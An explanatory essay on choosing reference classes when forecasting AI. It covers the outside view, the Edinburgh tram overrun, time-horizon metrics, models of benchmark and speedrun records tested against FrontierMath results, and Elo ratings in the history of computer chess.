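# Choosing Reference Classes When Forecasting Methods Are Borrowed for AI

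## What is a reference class, and what comes along with a borrowed forecasting method?

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in the future, how many people will use them and how much money they will make. The field has only a short record of its own, so forecasters borrow many of their methods, including growth curves from epidemiology, survival statistics from medicine, ratings from chess and cost curves from the history of technology. Each borrowed method assumes that AI resembles the subject the method was developed for. Someone who fits an epidemic curve to AI, for example, assumes, at least implicitly, that AI progress and epidemics belong to one class of things that behave alike.

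A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a city closed within a year, the base rate of closure is 30%, which is a sensible first guess for the next restaurant. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which past cases count as similar.

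### The outside view

Much of the modern thinking on reference classes goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote for the US defence research agency. They separated two kinds of information. For a publisher guessing the sales of a new novel, the book's own author, style and plot are singular information, while the sales of other novels are distributional information. People rely heavily on singular information, even when it is limited and unreliable, and neglect distributional information.

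A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps at 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Planners who work through the details one by one tend to overlook this, so they underestimate how long the project will take, sometimes even when underestimating costs them money. Kahneman and Tversky named this error the planning fallacy. Their remedy was to ask how long similar projects usually take. In later writing, the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case, and the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases.

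The two psychologists did not want the expert's hunch thrown away. They wanted it pulled towards the class average, by an amount that depends on how well hunches predict outcomes:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{class average} + \rho \times (\text{hunch} - \text{class average})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between past hunches and past outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, the average book of its type sells 4,000, and $\rho$ is about 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If past hunches had been no guide to outcomes, $\rho$ would be zero and every book of that type would get the same forecast, 4,000. They offered the procedure as a suggestion and said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

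In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had known about the comparable teams all along, but had not thought to base a forecast on them until the colleague asked.

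### Flyvbjerg's method and the Edinburgh tram

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned the outside view into a routine that a government department could follow. Reference class forecasting has three steps:

1. Pick a class of past, similar projects, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class, for instance how far each project overran its budget.
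3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its estimate accordingly.

The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. Its reference class for rail contained 46 projects. Promoters had to add 40% to a rail project's estimated cost if they would accept an even chance of going over budget, and 57% if they wanted an 80% chance of staying within it.

Flyvbjerg gives the planned Edinburgh Tram Line 2 as the first practical use of the method. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail figures to the base cost instead. That gave £357 million at the 50% level (255 × 1.40) and £400 million at the 80% level (255 × 1.57). Arup thought even these estimates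 were probably low, because the project was at an earlier stage than the projects used to calculate the rail figures.

The City of Edinburgh Council reported a final cost of £776.7 million for the tram. The public Edinburgh Tram Inquiry found in *Chapter 25* that this left out third-party claims, compensation to businesses and the cost of extra borrowing, among other things, and put its best estimate at £835.7 million. Neither figure is directly comparable with the promoter's £320 million, which was for a line that nobody built. That line, Line 2, was to run from Newbridge, west of the airport, to St Andrew Square in the city centre, according to the inquiry's *Chapter 1*. Planners later merged parts of two lines, and the tram that opened in May 2014 ran from the airport to York Place. The 2004 figures are also in older pounds, which were worth more.

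A fairer test starts from the 2007 business case, which priced a line from the airport to Newhaven at £498 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the overrun at 52% after inflation. That falls between the 40% and the 57%, but the rail class did less well than this suggests, because the tram stopped at York Place, well short of Newhaven, and the 52% rests on the council's lower figure for the cost. The inquiry added the missing stretch at an estimated £207.3 million and put the whole route at more than £1,043 million, against an approved budget of £545 million. The 52% also comes from a report in which Flyvbjerg was assessing his own method.

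Oxford Global Project, a consultancy that Flyvbjerg chairs, applied the same three steps to the missing stretch. The Herald reported that the council finished it for £207.3 million, exactly the estimate. One success is weak evidence that the method works, and Flyvbjerg has warned that builders may spend a reserve simply because it is there.

The more useful lesson is how the planners chose their reference class. They had several options, and their choice mattered more than any of the arithmetic that followed.

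| Class for the Edinburgh tram | Past projects | Overrun in the class, or allowance drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard civil engineering | 3, all roads | allowance of up to 44% |
| Light rail in Britain and Ireland | 7 | none above 25% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 13 | allowance of up to 66% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% for an even chance, 57% for an 80% chance |

In 2005 the planners put their tram in the class with the three roads, then cut the allowance for optimism from 44% to 24% because they said they were managing their risks well. By 2007 they had dropped the allowance altogether. They ran a computer simulation of their own list of risks and concluded that an extra 15% would suffice with 90% confidence. For the rail class, the same confidence required 68%. The seven light-rail schemes would also have been a poor guide, although they were the most similar projects by any ordinary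 standard. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found light rail statistically similar to other rail, so a forecaster who keeps only the trams discards good evidence to get a closer resemblance.

### One question, three probabilities

The Edinburgh planners had run into the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes, the classes have different base rates, and the data alone don't determine which class to use. The logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1876, and philosophers and statisticians have been proposing rules for choosing a class ever since.

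Here is an AI version with invented numbers. A research group publishes a new benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models. Its tasks are office jobs that take a person several hours. Three forecasters estimate the chance that any model will score above 90% within two years. The first takes all 100 AI benchmarks of the past decade, finds that models passed 90% within two years on 40 of them, and answers 40%. The second objects that AI progress has sped up, takes only the 30 most recent benchmarks, finds that models passed 90% in time on 21, and answers 70%. The third thinks task length is the relevant feature, finds ten benchmarks made of long tasks, sees that models passed 90% in time on two, and answers 20%.

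None of them has made a mistake. Combining their criteria, by using only benchmarks that are both recent and made of long tasks, may leave too few cases. If there are four such benchmarks and one pass, the base rate is 25%, and one more pass would have doubled it. Kahneman and Tversky noted in 1977 that the widest class gives the most reliable statistics but the loosest comparison, while the class that fits best may be too small to include the outcome that is about to happen.

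They also suggested getting around this problem by changing the quantity being compared, which forecasters do too rarely. Development costs are hard to compare across technologies, since a new aircraft and a new drug have little in common. Percentage overruns are easier to compare because they measure how realistic planners are, and planners are much the same everywhere. Every percentage in the table depends on this change of quantity.

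### Numbers, curves and procedures

A forecaster who goes to another field can come back with a number, a curve or a procedure. They need different kinds of likeness.

The number is a base rate, such as Arup's 57%. Anyone who borrows it assumes that the new case is like a random draw from the reference class, with nothing that makes it systematically cheaper, faster or safer than the rest. They don't need to know why the old projects overran. Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, which is a problem for anyone forecasting AI.

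A curve is a formula for growth or decline. The simplest is exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles in a fixed time, its doubling time. The logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out that way, grows fastest at its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling $K$:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where $r$ sets the speed and $t_0$ is the date of the midpoint. Usually the borrower takes only the shape and fits $K$, $r$ and $t_0$ to the new data, so the two cases may differ in size and speed. What they must have in common is whatever produces the shape. Growth has to be roughly in proportion to what is already there, and something has to run out. If that is missing the curve may still fit the past very well, since three adjustable constants will accommodate a great many rising lines, and then fail on the future.

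A procedure is a way of asking people and combining their answers, for instance by taking the median of a group or by pulling each hunch towards an average. It seems to be the safest thing to borrow because using it requires no assumption about how AI behaves. But it does require the assumption that the forecasters are in much the same position as the people for whom the procedure worked. Kahneman and Tversky give an example of how much this can matter. When weather forecasters stated a range for the next day's temperature, the range held about as often as they claimed. When people in other studies gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. The psychologists attribute the difference to repetition and prompt feedback. Someone who forecasts AI ten years ahead lacks the daily feedback that weather forecasters get.

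Curves are where most of the trouble comes from, and for a curve to move between two fields the fields should share four things. These are the carry-over conditions, each given here with a way of failing it:

- The kind of quantity measured: a forecaster who takes a rule about sprint times, which are in seconds, and applies it to an exam score will sooner or later predict more than full marks.
- The cause of change: infections multiply because sick people infect others, whereas a company's purchases of computer chips grow because managers approve the money, and managers can stop approving it next quarter.
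- The variable the change is plotted against: if a product gets cheaper with each doubling of the number made, a price curve drawn against calendar years goes wrong as soon as the factories speed up or slow down.
- The limit to growth: an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, but nobody knows the corresponding ceiling for the revenue of AI companies.

Base rates and procedures raise fewer problems. A base rate has no slope and needs no ceiling, but it still becomes outdated when the cause behind it changes.

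### What there is to forecast

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, raised two of these conditions early. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, noted that a simple exponential often describes a technology's improvement surprisingly well, but that the right measure of progress and the variable that drives it can be hard to find. For AI, that variable might be time or some measure of research effort. Brundage preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural, because how good AI is depends on whether an algorithm runs on a home computer or on the world's largest cluster.

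Forecasters need to define "AI progress" before they can choose a reference class for it. One candidate is the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. This is a single event that has not happened. Kahneman and Tversky counted predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia among the essentially unique problems, with little or no distributional information to use, and predicting the date of AGI looks like another. The target is also unclear because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and trails them at others, a problem Brundage raised in 2015.

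The use and revenue of AI models are easier to count than their abilities, and it is natural to compare them with those of earlier products and companies. Both depend on prices, habits and sales staff as well as on what the models can do, so a revenue forecast can be badly wrong even when a forecast of ability is right.

Benchmark scores are the most common target. A score runs from 0 to 100% and depends on which tasks the designers included. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since overtaken by newer models, fully completed 15 of them, or 14%. It completed 24% of the tasks that would take people less than 45 minutes, and that share fell steadily as tasks got longer, to none of those that would take about three to six hours. The same model would have scored higher if the benchmark had included more short tasks.

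The time horizon makes that dependence on length into the measurement itself. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, set out the calculation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Skilled people do each task first. The task's length $t$ is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, an average that a single very slow run distorts less than it would an ordinary one. The model then attempts the same tasks, and the testers mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally they fit a logistic curve to the results:

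$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The fit gives two numbers for each model, $h$ and $\beta$. When a task's length $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon. $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms, would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less, which a headline giving only the 50% figure would not show.

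This logistic curve has the same formula as the S-curve of growth, but it is plotted against task length for one model at one moment, so it does not forecast anything. To make a forecast, someone has to plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates and extend the line.

Forecasters who extend the time-horizon trend usually work in doublings, so they treat a rise from 3 minutes to 30 as the same amount of progress as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR had assumed that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, whereas they let the data determine the shape. The line was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes,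 where tasks that took people far longer were hardly any harder for the AI systems. The first tenfold rise is therefore much easier than the second. A small improvement can take a model quickly through the flat range, and a forecaster who measures a doubling time there will expect the same pace on longer tasks, where each doubling requires more improvement.

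## Do models of sporting records predict AI benchmark records?

The best score on a benchmark, like the fastest time in the 100 metres, is a record that stands until somebody beats it. Statisticians have modelled sporting records for decades, so a forecaster might start with their methods to predict how far the top AI score will rise.

### The best of many attempts

The older model from athletics treats every performance as a random draw, and the record as the best draw so far. Records can therefore fall without athletes getting any better, because with enough attempts someone eventually beats the previous best by chance. *Statistics of records* calculates how much records should improve from repetition alone, and concludes that athletes truly improved in only 20–50% of the disciplines whose world records it examines.

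Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes these best draws. It relies on a convenient fact: for most ordinary distributions, the part beyond a high threshold $u$ has roughly the same form,

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\gamma y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

where $X$ is a performance, measured so that higher is better, $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the tail thins out. If $\gamma$ is negative, the tail stops at $u + \sigma/|\gamma|$, which is the best performance possible. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (2025) puts $\gamma$ at about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women, using the top 5% or so of performances. Its estimate of the fastest time a man could ever run is 9.56 seconds, two hundredths better than Usain Bolt's record from 2009.

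The same theory can be used to estimate how long a record will last. *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) gives almost every swimming record an expected remaining life of under five years, but about 11 years for two outstanding ones, held by Katie Ledecky and Sarah Sjöström. According to *How much can a human being lift?* (2026), other statisticians have used these tools to ask whether human longevity has a limit.

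Models of sporting records need a lot of data from a population that changes slowly. An AI leaderboard has few entries, and most come from different models. Even in athletics the number of attempts is hard to establish, according to *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), because leaderboards keep only the best performances.

The model of sporting records fits AI much better when one fixed AI model attempts the same problems repeatedly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, ran this kind of test with FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported in October 2025 that, in 32 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. The limit in that title applied only to the models of the day, because a new model's results are drawn from a different distribution.

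### Why the waits should get longer

The random-draw model also gives the chance of a new record without any knowledge of the sport. After $N$ attempts, the next attempt has a 1 in $N + 1$ chance of being the best so far, so records become rarer. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) illustrates this with a record in the top 10% of the distribution, which takes about ten attempts to beat. The record that replaces it will, on average, be in the top 5% and take about 20 attempts to beat.

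That makes it look as if the wait doubles each time, but the true factor is larger, because some new records land much closer to the extreme. If the old record is in the top fraction $p$, the new one is in the top fraction $p \times U$, where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The average of $-\ln U$ is exactly 1, so on a logarithmic average each record multiplies the next wait by $e$, about 2.7. Erdil and Sevilla prove that if the $i$-th record arrives on attempt $N_i$, then

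$$\lim_{i \to \infty} N_i^{1/i} = e$$

for any continuous distribution, since only the ranking of the attempts matters.

If attempts came at a constant rate, a one-month wait between records would grow to about four and a half years after four more records. Fifty records would take something like $10^{21}$ attempts.

In video games and AI benchmarks, by contrast, Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records stayed constant or at most lengthened slowly and linearly. They thought this was so clear from the plots that it needed no statistical test.

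The economist Charles Jones offers a way to rescue the model. If people combine ideas, $N$ ideas give $2^N$ possible combinations, so the effective number of attempts grows exponentially and cancels the growing gaps between records. Erdil and Sevilla object that a modeller who chooses both the distribution and the rate of attempts can fit any series of records, so the fit explains little.

Attempts at AI benchmark records also build on each other, unlike independent draws. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a machine-learning contest, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight chips. Each entrant can start from the winning program, whereas a sprinter cannot start with the record holder's physical abilities. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten records, which fell from 45 minutes to 7.8. One entrant introduced a better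 optimiser, the next record came from improving that optimiser, and later ones came from changes to the model's architecture and number format.

### Twenty-five video games

Erdil and Sevilla wanted to forecast AI benchmarks, but benchmarks use many different metrics, and even the most-improved benchmarks had only around 15 improvements. So they first studied speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible under agreed rules. Every speedrunning record is a time, some series of records are long, and speedrun.com keeps them all in a public database.

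Sevilla analysed these records in 2021 but could not beat the simplest forecast, that the record will not change. For the 2023 paper, Sevilla and his co-author took the 100 most popular games and kept every category with at least 50 records. A category is one game played under one set of rules. This left 25 categories and 1,731 records. A larger sample of 53 categories gave much the same results.

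The pattern they exploited is that improvements shrink as records accumulate. If $R_t$ is the $t$-th record in a category, their regression is

$$\log \log \frac{R_t}{R_{t+1}} = \alpha + \beta \log t + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random error. The inner logarithm measures the improvement in relative terms, so a cut from 100 seconds to 90 counts the same as one from 1,000 to 900. The rest of the formula makes that improvement a power law in $t$, with a typical size of $e^{\alpha} t^{\beta}$. Fitted to the first 50 records of each category, $\alpha$ averages −2.48 and $\beta$ averages −0.93. The typical first improvement therefore cuts the time by about 8%, the tenth by 1% and the fiftieth by 0.2%.

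Each category has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the model treats these as random effects, meaning draws from a distribution that all the categories share. Estimates for a category with few records therefore stay close to the average across categories, while those for a category with a long history depend more on its own data. This closely resembles the correction Kahneman and Tversky proposed for the publisher's hunch, except that the size of the adjustment towards the class average is estimated from the data.

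Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by fitting it to the first ten records of each category and forecasting the size of each of the 1,481 improvements that followed.

| Forecast | Mean $L^2$ error | Mean $L^1$ error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.33% | 0.77% |
| Moving average of recent improvements | 3.32% | 0.68% |
| Separate power law for each category | 3.22% | 0.62% |
| Power law with random effects | 3.20% | 0.59% |

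The model beats the no-change forecast by about 23% on the $L^1$ error, which counts all misses in proportion to their size. The gain is tiny on the $L^2$ error, which counts large misses more heavily, because most of that error comes from a few huge improvements that no method predicted. Sharing information helps most when the series are short. With only three records per category to learn from, the model's $L^2$ error was 3.29%, against 3.54% for separate power laws. With 30 records, the separate power laws did slightly better.

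But the no-change forecast was easy to beat here, because all 1,481 cases were improvements and it was certain to be wrong every time. Erdil and Sevilla also ran a fairer test. They added a simple model of the gaps between records and forecast where each record would stand eight weeks later. Records often survive that long, so the no-change forecast could be right. Their model's error was 3.17%, against 3.99% for no change, which solved the problem Sevilla had left open.

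### From seconds to test scores

For AI benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla collected results published up to November 2021 from the website Papers with Code. The data covered 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, all with scores between 0 and 100%. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements.

Test scores have a fixed minimum and maximum, so the paper converts each error rate $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and measures improvements on that scale. Cutting errors from 2% to 1% then counts about the same as cutting them from 50% to 33%, and no forecast can exceed a perfect score. This fixes the mismatch in one of the carry-over conditions, the kind of quantity measured.

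Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, holding back the last improvement on each and then forecasting it. The $L^2$ error was 16.9%, against 24.0% for a forecast of no change. This gain is far bigger than in speedrunning, although the no-change forecast was again bound to do worse. The test did not show that a power law was the right shape. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially had an error of 17.3%, and Erdil and Sevilla say they cannot tell from their data which is correct.

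Erdil and Sevilla's first conclusion about AI, that benchmarks were far from saturation, comes from the exponent $\beta$. The total of all future improvements is a sum of terms like $t^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is below −1, the terms shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite, as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … does, and the record levels off short of perfection. If $\beta$ is −1 or higher, the sum grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, and the record approaches the limit of the scale. The exponent was −0.93 for speedruns, close to the border, and −0.57 for AI benchmarks, so Erdil and Sevilla saw no sign of an approaching floor on the error rate. They still expected that most benchmarks have such a floor and that progress would slow near it.

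The AI series had about four improvements each, and the speedrunning results give a reason to doubt that an exponent estimated from so few records is informative about a ceiling. With only the first ten records of each speedrunning category, the average exponent was −1.30, which under Erdil and Sevilla's formula implies that the typical game would level off at about 64% of its first recorded time. With 50 records, the average was −0.93, which implies no floor.

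Erdil and Sevilla's second conclusion was that sudden large improvements are rare but possible. One standard deviation around the trend is a factor of about $e$ in either direction. Two standard deviations are a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, which a normal distribution exceeds about 2% of the time. They round this to about one improvement in 50 being ten times the recent size. Without that rounding, a tenfold jump would come about once in 60 improvements if the standard deviation is 1.08, the fitted value, or once in 95 if it is 1.

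### FrontierMath Tier 4

In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, the hardest level, to FrontierMath. It had 50 research-level problems, two of them public, so models were scored on the other 48. According to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini had the best early score, 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then solved six, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the next result, 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the table below, the next score comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Other models set records in between, so a row can cover more than one improvement.

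| Model | Score | Log-odds of success | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | −2.70 | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.90 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | −1.45 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.49 | 0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5 (corrected problems) | 87.8% | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6 Astra (corrected problems) | 97.6% | 3.71 | 1.73 |

AI took 14 months to saturate FrontierMath Tier 4. By September 2026 it had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

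The 2023 model would have predicted far less improvement. With its average values for AI, the typical improvement shrinks from 0.21 log-odds units for the first to 0.05 for the thirteenth. Thirteen typical improvements, as many as in the longest series in the data, add up to about 1.1 units, which would take a score from 6% to 17%. Allowing for occasional large jumps raises the expected total to about 2 units, which would take the score to roughly a third. The top score on Tier 4 rose by 6.4 units, in steps that did not shrink.

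Some of that movement came from changes to the test. From November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If no model could have been marked right on those 19 problems before the changes, the highest possible score was 62%, and the step from 38% to 87.8% reflects both better models and a better test. Near the top, a single problem can also change the result a lot. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. One more wrong answer would have lowered its result by 0.7 units, almost as much as the whole first step in the table.

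Leaked answers are a less likely explanation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those, compared with 55% of the problems Epoch AI had withheld.

On this evidence, the first conclusion holds up if it means that scores at the time had plenty of room to rise. Tier 4 scores did not level off well short of full marks, and the expected slowdown near the top is hard to find. The exponent relates improvements to the number of past records and includes no dates, so it could never have shown how soon saturation would come. Anyone who took "far from saturation" to mean that saturation was a long time away would have been badly wrong.

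The conclusion about jumps is harder to judge. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when the best earlier score in its comparison was 30.2%. On the log-odds scale, that is a jump of 7.7 units, about 36 times the typical first improvement in the 2023 data. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports only 62.7% for the same model under the standard set-up. The higher score came from a set-up that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A rise from 30.2% to 62.7% is a jump of 1.4 units, about six times the typical first improvement.

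One jump of this size is consistent with a rate of one in 50, because OpenAI's tables cover about 40 benchmarks and the new model barely moved the record on several of them. The estimate is probably too low, though, because Erdil and Sevilla fitted their model only to benchmarks with at least three improvements, which excludes any that were solved in one or two large jumps.

Log-odds also can't handle a perfect score, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. This mattered little in 2021, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's previous model scored 78.5%, so the formula would treat the improvement as infinite.

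### Effort, trend breaks and retired benchmarks

Counting records instead of days or attempts made the speedrunning data regular, but it also makes the method of little use when planning for a particular year. Erdil and Sevilla modeled the timing of records in games but not in AI. To predict a date, a forecaster needs to separately estimate how often AI records will be broken, which depends on how many people are trying and how much they spend.

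Spending more can improve a result even when the model stays the same. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, released on 1 September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in the official run, which cost roughly $20,000. It solved five with more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000. Someone tracking only the record could wrongly attribute the increase to a better model.

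The models also leave out trend breaks, as Erdil and Sevilla acknowledge. Records in a few of their games improved slowly for a while and then suddenly sped up, but there were too few such cases to model. Sport has trend breaks too. Nike's Vaporfly running shoe cut the energy needed to run by about 4% in laboratory tests, according to *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021). In January 2020 World Athletics banned soles thicker than 40 mm and allowed only one carbon plate per shoe. Swimming had a similar dispute over full-body suits ten years earlier.

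Governing bodies in sport can limit a new technology to keep old and new records comparable. Nobody does that for AI benchmarks, whose purpose is to find out what the new technology can do. When a new kind of model breaks the trend, the testers write a harder test. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in 2024 because models were doing too well on older mathematics benchmarks, and added Tier 4 when they began to do well on the first three tiers.

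This turnover biases the reference class. The benchmarks people still follow are mostly the ones AI has not solved, so a sample of them tends to look far from saturation however fast AI is improving. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems. A forecaster extending the Tier 4 record would have had to start again on the Erdős problems, with only one record to work from.

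## Can chess-style ratings be used to forecast AI?

Chess ratings largely avoid the problem of retired benchmarks because they rate players against each other instead of against a fixed set of questions. One series can run for decades, so ratings are attractive to anyone who wants a long trend line for AI.

### From results to ratings

Chess federations use a system designed by the physicist Arpad Elo. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, starts from a single rule: the gap $x$ between two players' ratings fixes the share of points the higher-rated one should expect,

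$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect 50% each. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%.

After each game, both ratings move towards the result:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K\,(S - p)$$

Here $S$ is the actual score, $p$ is the expected score and $K$ sets how fast ratings respond. Suppose a player rated 1600 plays one rated 1800, with $K = 20$. The weaker player's expected score is 0.24. A win raises their rating by 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, and a loss lowers it by about 5. The World Chess Federation makes $K$ four times as large for beginners as for anyone who has ever reached 2400, since a beginner's strength changes faster.

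Statisticians use the Bradley–Terry model for paired comparisons of all kinds. It gives each player a positive strength $s$, and the probability that player $i$ beats player $j$ is $s_i/(s_i + s_j)$. If $s = 10^{R/400}$, where $R$ is the player's rating, this is Elo's formula. Elo's method updates ratings game by game, while a Bradley–Terry analysis usually takes all the games at once and finds the strengths that make the results most probable.

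Both methods assume that a single number can describe a player's strength. If Ann is 200 points ahead of Ben, and Ben is 200 ahead of Cal, then Ann should score 91% against Cal even if they have never met. That prediction fails if Cal's style happens to trouble Ann. Both methods also assume that players change slowly compared with how often they play, and that the recorded games are a fair sample, which they aren't if players hide their losses.

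The last assumption is that games connect all the players in the pool. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so if an isolated club added 500 points to every member's rating, nobody could detect the change from games within the club. Regan notes that early chess computers had this problem, because games between computers did not connect their ratings to the human scale.

### Computers against Kasparov

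In a book written between 1986 and 1989, the inventor Ray Kurzweil observed that chess computers were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human play was essentially fixed. According to *Kurzweil Says It's Just a Matter of Time* (2002), he projected that computers would catch up with the best humans in 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) charts the rise in computer ratings from 800 points in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, an average of about 46 a year.

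Forecasters at the time understood why the line was straight. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves, and *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that each extra half-move of depth added about 200 rating points and required examining about six times as many positions. Each sixfold increase in speed therefore added about 200 points, and since computers were getting exponentially faster, ratings rose by a steady amount each year. Moravec estimates that the number of move sequences examined increased ten millionfold in total. This equals about nine sixfold increases, or 1,800 points, close to the 1,900 on the chart. The match is partly luck, because Moravec also credits better programming and stored openings for the rise.

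Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, the machine that led to Deep Blue, applied the rule directly. They calculated that a thousandfold increase in speed would let their next machine search nearly four half-moves deeper, adding about 800 points and taking it to 3400, some 500 above Kasparov's record. They thought it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992". *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)* (Alliot, 1990) translates a French commentator's objection that a machine with that rating would score about 24 points out of 25 against Kasparov, so the team should have predicted a rout. Hsu replied that the 3400 figure was "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

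A rival group led by Hans Berliner concluded in the same year that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Blue's performance fell between the two forecasts. It examined about 200 million positions a second, which by the 200-point rule should have given it a rating above 3200. Regan estimates its rating at 2850, plus or minus 190, from the quality of its moves in the 1997 match. The yearly trend did better than the engineers' rule because it summarized what machines had achieved, including the delays and the shrinking returns from deeper search.

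It also helped that the event was a chess match, which is what a rating predicts. But the date was less certain than the one-year error suggests. The match had only six games, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that the win does not prove Deep Blue had the higher rating. On a Swedish list of chess programs, the top rating did not pass the best human rating until 2006, when it was 2902 against 2851.

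That later date is also uncertain, because the Swedish testers rate programs by playing them against each other. ChessBase's *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* explains that points won this way may not carry over to games against people, because a program that searches 17 moves deep has a big advantage over one that searches 15, but a human opponent doesn't think nearly that far ahead. A forecaster in 1990 with a good trend line could have expected computers to overtake people around the turn of the century, but should not have claimed much more precision than that.

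### Ten more years for Go

Go was the obvious next test. *Notch one more for computers* quotes a 1997 New York Times article suggesting that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. By 2014 the best programs had reached the level of strong amateurs. One of them, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional after starting with four extra stones on the board as a handicap.

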